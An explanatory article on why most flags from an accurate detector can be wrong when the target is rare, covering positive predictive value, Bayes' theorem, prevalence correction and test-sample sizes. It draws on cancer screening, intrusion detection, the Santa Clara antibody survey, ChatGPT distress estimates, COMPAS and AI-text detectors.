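# Automated detectors and human review: how base rates and sequential testing determine whether a flag is right

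## What a positive result tells you

Many institutions search large numbers of cases for something rare. Hospitals screen healthy people for cancer, banks score card payments for fraud, police scan crowds with face-recognition cameras, and companies that sell access to AI models run classifiers on conversations to find misuse. Usually an automated detector first examines every case and flags those that score above its threshold. Each flagged case then goes to a next step, such as another test or a human reviewer. Most flags can be wrong even if the detector seldom errs. How many are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of tested cases in which the target is present.

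Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are real (the target is present) and 999,000 are harmless. The detector flags 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, which makes 900 right flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Only 8.3% of the 10,890 flags, about one in twelve, point to a real case.

| | Real | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
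| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The four inner cells are called true positives (900), false positives (9,990), false negatives (the 100 real cases that the detector missed) and true negatives (989,010).

Reading down a column gives the detector's own error rates. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 99%.

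Someone who has a result can read across its row to see how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV, or precision) is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 900 out of 10,890. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless, here 989,010 out of 989,110, or 99.99%. The second figure is weak evidence that the detector works, because 99.9% of all cases are harmless and a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

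### Bayes' theorem, in counts and in odds

The PPV came from dividing one count by another. Bayes' theorem is the same division with rates in place of counts. The 900 right flags are 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.9, and the 9,990 wrong ones are 1,000,000 × 0.999 × 0.01. The million appears in every term, so it cancels:

$$P(\text{real}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9+0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.083$$

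The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the base rate times the sensitivity, and the denominator is that same product plus the product of the harmless share and the false-positive rate.

There is a second way to write the theorem that is easier to use in one's head. Odds compare the real cases with the harmless ones directly, and before the test they stand at 1 to 999. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a given result occurs in real cases than in harmless ones; for a flag it is 90% divided by 1%, which is 90. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after the result:

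$$\frac{1}{999}\times 90=\frac{90}{999}\approx\frac{1}{11}$$

To get back to a probability, divide 90 by 90 + 999, which gives 8.3% again.

The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which describes the detector, from the prior odds, which describe the pool of cases. The PPV combines the two. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of teaching slides for psychologists, Vrieze (2016) applies one test with a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90% at two clinics. Its likelihood ratio is 8.75 at both. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the disorder at the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance at the clinic where 25% do. With several test results, the prior odds can be multiplied by each likelihood ratio in turn, provided the tests err independently of each other.

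A flag in the running example is strong evidence, even though most flagged cases are not real. It raises the probability that a case is real from 0.1% to 8.3%, some 83-fold. The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 10% divided by 99%, or about 0.1, so it lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. Out of a million cases, the detector flags about eleven thousand, which include nine tenths of the real ones, but a flag doesn't establish that any particular case is real.

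### The same detector at other base rates

Leave the detector alone and change only the pool of a million cases:

| Base rate | Real cases | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |

The number of wrong flags stays between 9,000 and 10,000 in all three rows, because the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases and nearly everyone in the pool is harmless. The number of right flags falls in proportion to the number of real cases, from 90,000 to 9. Anyone who works with the detector at a base rate of 10% will learn from experience to trust it, and will be badly wrong if they trust it as much in a pool where the target is rare.

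By the odds form of Bayes' rule, half of all flags are right when the prior odds are 1 to 90, a base rate of about 1.1%. At lower base rates, most flags are wrong.

In the running example, lowering the false-positive rate would improve the PPV much more than raising sensitivity. Perfect sensitivity would add 100 correct flags and lift the PPV only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Reaching a PPV of 50% at the present sensitivity would require a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, an eleventh of the present rate.

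"Base rate" here means the rate among the cases actually tested. In a textbook example, police officers use breathalysers that detect every drunk driver but also wrongly register drunkenness in 5% of sober ones. If one driver in a thousand is drunk and the officers stop cars at random, a driver who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being drunk. If they stop a car because it was swerving, the driver was much more likely to be drunk even before the test, so the 2% no longer applies. Finding out the true rate among the tested cases is often the hardest part.

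### "Flagged if real" and "real if flagged"

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. "The detector gets 90% of them right" could mean that it flags 90% of the real cases (sensitivity) or that 90% of its flags are real (PPV). In the running example, the first statement is true and the second overstates PPV by a factor of eleven. The difference is easy to see in basketball, where most professional players are tall but hardly any tall people are professional players. It is much easier to miss with an unfamiliar test.

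By Bayes' theorem, the PPV equals the sensitivity times the number of real cases, divided by the number of flags. So the PPV and the sensitivity are equal only if the detector raises exactly as many flags as there are real cases. Here it raises 10,890 flags for 1,000 real cases. The formula also limits the PPV when nobody has measured the sensitivity. If a detector raises 10,890 flags and there are at most 1,000 real cases, its PPV cannot exceed 1,000/10,890, or about 9.2%.

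*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) discussed the tests that clinical psychologists used to classify patients. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), Meehl and Rosen noticed that clinicians tended to make the same mistake: they ignored the base rate and treated a sign's sensitivity as if it were its predictive accuracy.

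A prosecutor can make a similar error by mistaking the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that a matching person is innocent. William Thompson and Edward Schumann named this the prosecutor's fallacy in 1987. If a criminal left blood of a type that 10% of people share, and a suspect has that type, a prosecutor may claim a 90% chance of guilt. But in a town of 1,000 people, about 100 have that type and only one of them is the criminal, so if the blood is the only reason to suspect this person, the chance of guilt is about 1%.

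### What people answer when asked

In 1982, David Eddy reported how physicians interpreted a positive cancer test. In rounded figures, the patient had a 1% chance of cancer before the test, which detected 80% of cancers and gave a false positive in 10% of benign cases. About 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive result at around 75%. The right answer is 7.5%. Of 1,000 such patients, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without it, so only 8 of the 107 positive results are correct. Eddy's sample was informal, so the figure of 95 physicians is a rough impression.

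Casscells and colleagues ran a more careful version in 1978 with 20 interns, 20 fourth-year medical students and 20 attending physicians at four Harvard teaching hospitals, as Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan recount in Communications of the ACM. Respondents were given a disease with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. They had to estimate how likely it was that someone who tested positive was really ill, with no other information about the patient. Eleven of the 60 (18%) gave the correct answer, which is about 2%.

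The question doesn't state the test's sensitivity, but the answer is 2% if sensitivity is perfect and lower if it isn't. So although the question could be called unanswerable as written, the omission doesn't justify the high answers.

Mike and Hazzan gave the same problem to 98 students on data science or machine learning courses, using lions instead of a disease. An algorithm detects every photo of a lion but also wrongly detects a lion in 5% of other animal photos, and one photo in a thousand shows a lion. This time the students chose from a list of answers for the chance that a detected photo really shows a lion. The correct answer, 2%, was chosen by 39% of them, while 32% chose 95%. The list may have helped, since it allowed guessing. More than half of those who answered correctly cited Bayes' theorem in explaining their choice. Even so, 61% of the students did not choose the correct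 answer, although they were learning to build detectors.

The wrong answers in the two problems probably come from different mistakes. Eddy's physicians said 75%, close to the test's 80% sensitivity, as one would expect if they confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result. The same mistake in the lion problem would give 100%, the algorithm's sensitivity. The popular answer there, 95%, is 100% minus the false-positive rate, so these students seem to have read "5% of harmless photos get flagged" as "5% of flags are harmless". Someone who made that second mistake with the running example would think each flag was 99% likely to be right.

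The problem is easier to solve in whole numbers. In the breathalyser example, one driver in 1,000 is drunk and tests positive, and 50 of the 999 sober drivers also test positive, so one in 51 of the drivers who test positive is drunk. Little calculation is left because the counts already include the base rate. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that laypeople's answers came closer to Bayes' theorem with such counts, which they called natural frequencies, than with percentages. Hoffrage and colleagues later found the same among experts. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found that teaching people to translate percentages into counts worked better than teaching them to put numbers into the formula. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, recommends the format for reporting health statistics.

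Natural frequencies come from counting what happens in a pool taken as it is, so not all whole-number counts qualify. Suppose an engineer instead tests the running example's detector on a prepared set of 1,000 real and 1,000 harmless cases. It flags 900 of the real cases and 10 of the harmless ones, so 98.9% of the flags are right. That percentage is not a guide to the PPV in use, because the engineer chose the base rate of 50%.

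### How general the neglect is

Psychologists disagree about how much to conclude from all this. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, a collection of studies from the journal *Frontiers in Psychology*, describes a first wave of experiments under Ward Edwards in which people were too conservative, moving too little from their prior probability when new evidence came in. In a second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people made the opposite error of ignoring the prior, known as base-rate neglect. On the Harvard question, someone who updates too little would say less than 2%, and someone who ignores the prior would say 95%.

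The evidence on clinicians doesn't all show base-rate neglect either. According to the introduction to *Effect of Teaching Bayesian Methods*, a randomized trial with medical students, earlier studies found that clinicians' estimates were usually too conservative or just error-prone. In a study described in the Psychonomic Society's *#goCRPI*, Rottman and colleagues gave medical residents five short case histories and asked them to divide 100% among the possible diagnoses. Afterwards the residents estimated how common each disease was among patients who came to the hospital. They had given higher probabilities to the diseases they thought were more common.

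The association between the residents' prevalence ratings and their diagnoses is good evidence against the blanket claim that doctors ignore base rates, but weaker evidence that they use them well. It shows that prevalence moved their judgments in the right direction, but not whether it moved them far enough. The residents also rated prevalence after diagnosing, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their diagnoses. And they had some sense from their own work of how common these hospital diseases were, which is quite different from being given "1 in 1,000" on paper.

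*Equating Inverse Probabilities*, in its account of the work up to 1993, reports that some researchers did find people using base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them. In those experiments, even irrelevant base rates influenced people's answers.

Part of the disagreement over the base-rate fallacy is about what the right answer is. Jonathan Koehler argued in 1996 that the fallacy should be reconsidered. The philosopher Levi replied in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* that Koehler had blurred the difference between being required to set one's probability equal to a base rate and being permitted to. This difference matters in practice. For example, a fraud analyst may know that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent overall, and also that this payment came from a new account abroad, a group for which she has only a rough figure. The rough figure fits this payment better than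 the precise overall rate does. Levi allowed for probability judgments that stay indeterminate, and it may be more honest for the analyst to give a range than a single number.

None of this makes the physician's answer of 75% or the student's answer of 95% right, because those problems supplied a base rate and gave no reason to depart from it. People don't always neglect base rates, but trained people often get the answer wrong when the target is rare and the test is described in percentages, as it is for someone reading a detector's specification sheet.

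### When the base rate defeats the detector

Meehl and Rosen also argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than one could make from the base rate alone, and that nobody could tell whether most tests in the literature met this standard. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes' Rule for Clinicians*, wrote out the algebra that they had only alluded to.

The running example fails their standard. Calling every case harmless, without using the detector, gets 999,000 of the million right. Treating every flag as real and everything else as harmless gets only 989,910 right, because the detector corrects 900 errors but introduces 9,990 new ones. When the target is present in fewer than half the cases, a detector beats the blanket guess only if its PPV is above 50%, meaning that more of its flags are right than wrong.

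Vrieze gives real figures for a scale of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. At a base rate of 45%, the scale with a cutoff of 100 classified 88% of people correctly, compared with 55% for always predicting the more common outcome. At a base rate of 16%, both methods were right for 84% of people. The scale's PPV was then 50%, the value at which they should tie under the rule. With a looser cutoff of 90 at the same 16% base rate, the scale was right for only 74%, worse than always predicting the more common outcome.

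This standard counts all errors equally and applies when the test result is the final decision. Meehl and Rosen ruled out treating the flag itself as the diagnosis, but a hospital would gladly re-examine eleven healthy people to find one tumour.

The same arithmetic applies in computer security, where base rates are much lower. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation with a few dozen machines and one security officer. It produces 1,000,000 audit records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in about 10 records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, 2 of them real. If a system catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so about 66% of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that figure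 only falls to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are right even if the system catches every intrusion. At the running example's false-positive rate of 1%, the officer would face about 1,000 false alarms a day for the same two intrusions.

Axelsson argued that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He therefore recommended judging the false-positive rate against the number of intrusions one expects to find. If there are two attacks among 100,000 harmless events, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms. When he compared published results with his requirement, several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, including all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever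 is unusual. Some of the signature-based detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted how far those results would carry over to real networks.

According to the abstract of a later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

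Axelsson acknowledged that his numbers rest on assumptions. He thought operators would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false, but he based this on research on power stations and paper mills because nobody had tested it in computer security. His base rate of two intrusions a day was a guess about one imaginary network, and he called it subjective. With ten intrusions a day, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have been right in 91% of its alarms.

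## Estimating how common the target is

Axelsson had to guess his base rate, as most people do when they start building a detector. They can count flags, but the flag rate can be a poor estimate of the base rate. In the running example, the detector flags 10,890 of the million cases, or 1.089%. This overstates the base rate by a factor of about 11 because it includes 9,990 wrong flags. It also omits the 100 real cases that the detector missed.

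### Correcting the flag rate

Someone who knows the detector's error rates can work back from the flag rate to the base rate. Write $f$ for the flag rate, $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for the sensitivity and $q$ for the false-positive rate. Every flag comes from either a real case or a harmless one, so

$$f=\pi s+(1-\pi)q$$

Subtracting $q$ from both sides leaves $f-q=\pi(s-q)$, and therefore

$$\pi=\frac{f-q}{s-q}$$

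Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In the running example it gives (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%, the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails if the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate. Such a detector flags real and harmless cases at the same rate, so its flags carry no information about how many cases are real.

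The formula needs an accurate false-positive rate, and for rare targets it needs an extremely accurate one. Suppose the true rate is 1.0% but the engineers believe it is slightly lower or higher:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimate if the true base rate is 0.1% | Estimate if the true base rate is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% | 0.21% | 10.1% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 10.0% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% | 9.9% |

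An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate hardly matters when the target is common, but it doubles the estimate or makes it negative when the target is rare. The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the flag rate. Both are near 1% here, and the real cases are the small difference between them. A mistake about sensitivity does much less harm because it only rescales that difference. If the detector caught 80% of real cases instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.11%.

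So the engineers have to know the false-positive rate to within a margin much smaller than the base rate. They also need an interval for the base rate that allows for uncertainty about the false-positive rate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several standard methods treat the error rates as exactly known. The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed does allow for uncertainty, but it relies on a normal approximation and performs poorly.

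Having people examine a random sample without a detector runs into the same difficulty. A sample of 10,000 cases would contain about 10 real ones, so chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the reviewers also wrongly judged 1% of harmless cases to be real, they would add about 100 false cases to the 10 true ones.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

This problem caused a public dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 and 4 April 2020, researchers mostly from Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, a sign of past infection. They had recruited the volunteers through Facebook advertisements. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive.

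In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) first weighted the sample to match the county by zip code, sex and ethnicity, which raised the figure to 2.8%. They then corrected for the test's errors and estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, depending on which validation data they used. That would be 48,000 to 81,000 people, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. The estimates also implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from areas with outbreaks.

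The estimate was weak because the false-positive rate was uncertain. The test kit had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples from uninfected people, or about 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false, and the correction gives a base rate of about 1.3% before any weighting. But 2 errors in 401 samples are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, testing 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 57 positives, more than the survey found.

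Bendavid and colleagues warned that if the false-positive rate were above 2.1%, their estimate would fall below 1% and its interval would include zero. That threshold was just outside the range compatible with their validation data, but they had calculated it from the weighted figure of 2.8%. In the unweighted data, a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which is inside the range, would account for every positive.

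Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed the counts by treating the base rate, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns. They found which combinations fitted all the data at once: the 50 positives in the survey, the 399 correct negatives out of 401, and the 103 correct positives out of 122 samples from infected people. Their 95% interval for the base rate ran from 0% to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, fitted the same model to the same counts and got an interval of 0.09% to 1.8%, so it isn't safe to read much into whether the lower end is zero.

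The original team had used the delta method, which approximates the uncertainty from how the formula behaves near the best estimate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analyzed the Santa Clara data and found a second peak of plausible values at zero, which the delta method misses because it approximates only around the first peak.

More validation data helped less than one might expect. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recounts that the team gathered results on another 2,953 uninfected samples, bringing the total to 3,324 with 16 false positives. The false positive rate was again about 0.5%, with a much narrower margin of error. But these samples came from 13 separate studies, and pooling them assumes that the test errs equally often in all of them. One study had no false positives in 1,102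 samples, while another had 4 in 150.

Gelman and Carpenter therefore let the error rates vary between studies, which widened the interval to between 0% and 16%. The upper end was far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because only three studies had measured sensitivity, which left open the possibility that the test missed most infections. When they added the assumption that error rates differ only moderately between studies, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%. The answer depends on this assumption, which is a judgment, but they replied that the original team had made a stronger one by assuming no variation at all.

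In the published version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), the team kept its central estimates. It estimated prevalence at 1.2% before weighting (95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after (1.3% to 4.2%). The weighted estimate implies about 53,000 infections, compared with about 1,200 confirmed cases.

A Johns Hopkins review of *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* accepted that fewer than 5% of residents had antibodies but found the claim of 50-fold to 85-fold under-reporting unsupported. Both conclusions seem right. Gelman and Carpenter showed that the survey's 50 positives were compatible with the claim and also with almost no infections, so the survey could not be used to tell which was true. They did not show that the claim was false, and nobody believed that the county had no infections.

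### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

Companies that monitor conversations look for targets that are rarer still. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, the company estimated how often users of its chatbot showed signs of mental distress:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
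| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users and messages appear in more than one row.

OpenAI disclosed only the outline of its method. It wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, consulted clinicians on its definitions, and used a system that flags conversations. It acknowledged that finding a useful share of the real cases requires accepting some false positives. It did not publish a sensitivity, a false-positive rate or an interval with its estimates, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for the system's errors.

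Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the 0.01% of messages is a raw flag rate, harmless messages alone would produce it at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the rate in the running example. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

OpenAI similarly warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly. It said its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that later figures might not be comparable. For example, a rise from 0.07% to 0.14% could come from a broader definition of mania, with no change in the users.

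Human judgment is not a firm baseline either. When clinicians rated whether the chatbot's replies in these conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Recognising mania in a user is a different task, but if clinicians disagree anywhere near as often on that, they will disagree about far more users than the 7 in 10,000 OpenAI is trying to count.

### Choosing the reference population

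OpenAI's figure for the rate of possible psychosis or mania is seven times higher among users than among messages. Both rates can be correct because users and messages are different populations. A flagged case usually belongs to more than one population, and each has its own base rate.

Suppose that in the running example 10,000 of the million cases have already drawn a complaint, and that 200 of these are real. If the detector's error rates are the same with and without a complaint, its flags divide as follows:

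| Cases | Real | Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 with a complaint | 200 | 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 990,000 without | 800 | 0.08% | 720 | 9,892 | 6.8% |
| All 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |

The overall PPV of 8.3% is correct as an average, but it is far too low for flagged cases with a complaint and a little too high for those without one.

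Cases that a filter has already flagged have a different base rate from the service as a whole. Of the 10,890 flagged cases, 8.3% are real, so 8.3% is the base rate for the next test or reviewer. A manager who took that figure from the review queue and quoted it for the whole service would overstate how common real cases are by a factor of 83.

The fraud analyst's example suggests using the narrowest group that has a usable rate. The evidence that defines the group must not be counted twice. If the detector's score already takes complaints into account, a flag adds less evidence to a case with a complaint than the table suggests. The detector may also wrongly flag suspicious-looking harmless cases more often than ordinary harmless ones, which would lower the 65%.

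*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes earlier studies and the number of positive tests in large screening programmes as two common sources of base rates in medicine. Either can mislead if the people in it differ from those now being tested. The Santa Clara volunteers needed a Facebook account and a car, and some may have signed up because they had been ill and wanted to know why. Around the same time, *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reported antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) in the San Francisco Bay Area and one of 387 patients (0.26%) who had come to hospital there for reasons other than breathing problems. These much lower rates are only weak evidence against the Santa Clara estimate, since donors and patients without respiratory illness may have been less likely than other residents to have had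 the virus.

### Moving a tool to another population

COMPAS, a commercial program, scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, used a public dataset of 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida, to measure how often COMPAS's "high risk" flag for violence was right.

COMPAS had flagged 39.6% of the people whom police later arrested for a violent offence, and 9.2% of the others. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 4.3, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 5.8. The base rate in this group was 17.3%, and 47% of the people COMPAS flagged were later arrested for a violent offence (its PPV).

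Judges who decide whether to hold someone before trial face a rarer outcome. In most places, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. Pollanen calculated what the PPV would be at those rates if the likelihood ratio stayed at 4.3:

| Base rate | PPV | Basis | Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.3% | 47% | Measured in Broward County | 4.8 |
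| 5% | 18% | Projected | 19 |
| 3% | 12% | Projected | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | Projected | 49 |

Only the PPV of 47% comes from observed outcomes. The projections assume that COMPAS would separate the two groups equally well elsewhere, which may not hold. The Broward data use a broader definition of violent reoffending, so the projections change the outcome as well as the population. Error rates also varied within Broward County, where the false-positive rate was 4.9% for white defendants and 14.2% for Black defendants. Pollanen suggests that heavier policing gives some people longer records, and so higher scores, without making them more dangerous, but he does not claim that the data prove this.

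The 8% figure is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that the PPV falls. Even if the likelihood ratio doubled to 8.6, the PPV at a 2% base rate would be only 15%. Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of existing tools at roughly 2 to 6, far below the 49 needed for a flag to be right half the time. Rescaling the scores to suit the new base rate would make the stated probabilities more accurate, but it would not change how defendants are ranked, so the likelihood ratio at each cutoff would stay the same.

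The strongest objection is that the base rate among all defendants may be higher than 2% to 5%. Researchers can observe rearrests only among people whom judges released, and the people whom judges detained were probably more dangerous. Pollanen answers that even if the rate were 6% rather than 3%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16.

### When the base rate is unknown

If the base rate isn't known precisely, the honest approach is to calculate the PPV over a plausible range of base rates and report the full range of results. Brownstein and Chen (2021) did this for the Santa Clara survey in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. Using base rates from 0% to 5% and accounting for uncertainty in the test's error rates, they found that the PPV could be anywhere from 0% to 96%.

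Checking such a range against the number of flags raised can narrow it. A prevalence of 4.7% is near the top of Brownstein and Chen's range. If that share of the people tested had been infected, a test with about 82% sensitivity would have detected nearly 130 of them, but the survey had only 50 positives. The 4.7% figure was the upper limit of a weighted estimate for the county, so it is a poor guide to how many of those 50 results were right.

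In the running example, the observed flag rate is 1.089%, so a lower false-positive rate implies a higher base rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, the base rate is 0.21% and the PPV is 17%. At 1.089%, there are no real cases and the PPV is zero. Engineers who know the false-positive rate only to within a tenth of a percentage point should therefore report the PPV as between 0% and 17%.

Before a detector has run on a new pool, there is no flag rate against which to check an estimate of the base rate. Suppose the detector's error rates are known from elsewhere, and the base rate could be anything from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200. The PPV then lies between 1.8% and 31%. Most flags are wrong across that whole range, so a flag alone does not establish that a case is real, wherever in the range the base rate falls. Planning the reviewers' work requires a more precise estimate, because they might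 find a real case in about one in three flags or in fewer than one in fifty.

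## Measuring the detector and choosing its threshold

We calculated the PPV range in the last example as if we knew the detector's error rates. Engineers measure these rates by running the detector on cases whose true status they already know and counting its mistakes. When the target is rare, the false-positive rate is usually harder to measure accurately enough than the sensitivity, because it has to be so low.

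### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose the detector flags none of $n$ harmless test cases. Its false-positive rate could still be above zero, since a detector that errs once in a thousand cases will usually get through a hundred without a mistake. If the true rate is $q$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

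$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below applies it to the running example, with sensitivity held at 90%:

| Harmless cases, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | PPV at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 7.5% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 8.3% |
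| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

If a test on 40 cases produces no false flags, the PPV could still be anywhere from 1.2% to 100%. With no false flags in n cases, the 95% upper limit on the false positive rate is about 3/n. One false flag raises that limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Estimating a nonzero rate precisely takes even more cases. To measure a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points, engineers need about 38,000 harmless cases. They need that precision because an error of 0.1 points was enough to double the estimated base rate in the previous section. Measuring sensitivity well enough takes far fewer cases. If the detector flags 90 of 100 real cases, its sensitivity is probably between 82% and 95%, and across that range the running example's PPV only moves from 7.6% to 8.7%.

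The rule also assumes independent cases. If a detector's mistakes depend on a writer's style, 30,000 paragraphs by 40 writers provide much less evidence about its error rate than 30,000 paragraphs by different people.

### Detectors of AI-written text

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* describes a comparison of four programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The comparison appeared in the International Journal for Educational Integrity in June 2026. The researchers ran 160 academic papers through Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram. Humans wrote 40 of the papers, AI wrote 40, 40 combined human and AI writing, and 40 contained AI passages reworked to look more like student writing.

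The human papers were graduate theses from before ChatGPT, and none of the four programs classified any of them as AI-written. GPTZero gave the highest score, 5%. Turnitin gave no number for three of the theses because it treats scores below 20% as uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no false positives in 40 papers shows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 7.5%. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag 750 of them.

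The programs differed much more on AI text. According to NPR, Pangram detected AI use in 37 of the 40 combined papers and 37 of the 40 reworked ones. Each result is compatible with a sensitivity from 80% to 98%. For the papers written entirely by AI, Pangram estimated the AI share at 86% on average, while GPTZero and Copyleaks estimated it at 14%. Turnitin estimated it at 0% for 21 papers and gave no number for the other 19. A program that rarely flags anything will rarely flag an honest writer, so a false-positive rate is of little use without the sensitivity at the same threshold.

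Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had many more harmless cases. They obtained 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so they assumed that applicants through 2022 had not used AI and counted every flag on their essays as false.

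GPTZero labels a text "human", "mixed" or "AI" and attaches a low, medium or high confidence. Pangram uses the same three labels without a confidence level. The error rate depends heavily on which labels count as a flag. The false-positive columns give the lowest and highest of the three yearly rates from 2020 to 2022:

| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrong flag | Applicants flagged in 2025 |
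| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 46% |
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 56% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | 60% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | 72% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 76% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 63% |

Pangram has the lowest false-positive rate in the table if only its "AI" label counts as a flag, and the highest if "mixed" counts too. The rates are higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submits several essays. Isley and colleagues wanted an average rate below 1% per applicant, and only Pangram's "AI" label (0.3%) and GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence (0.8%) met that target.

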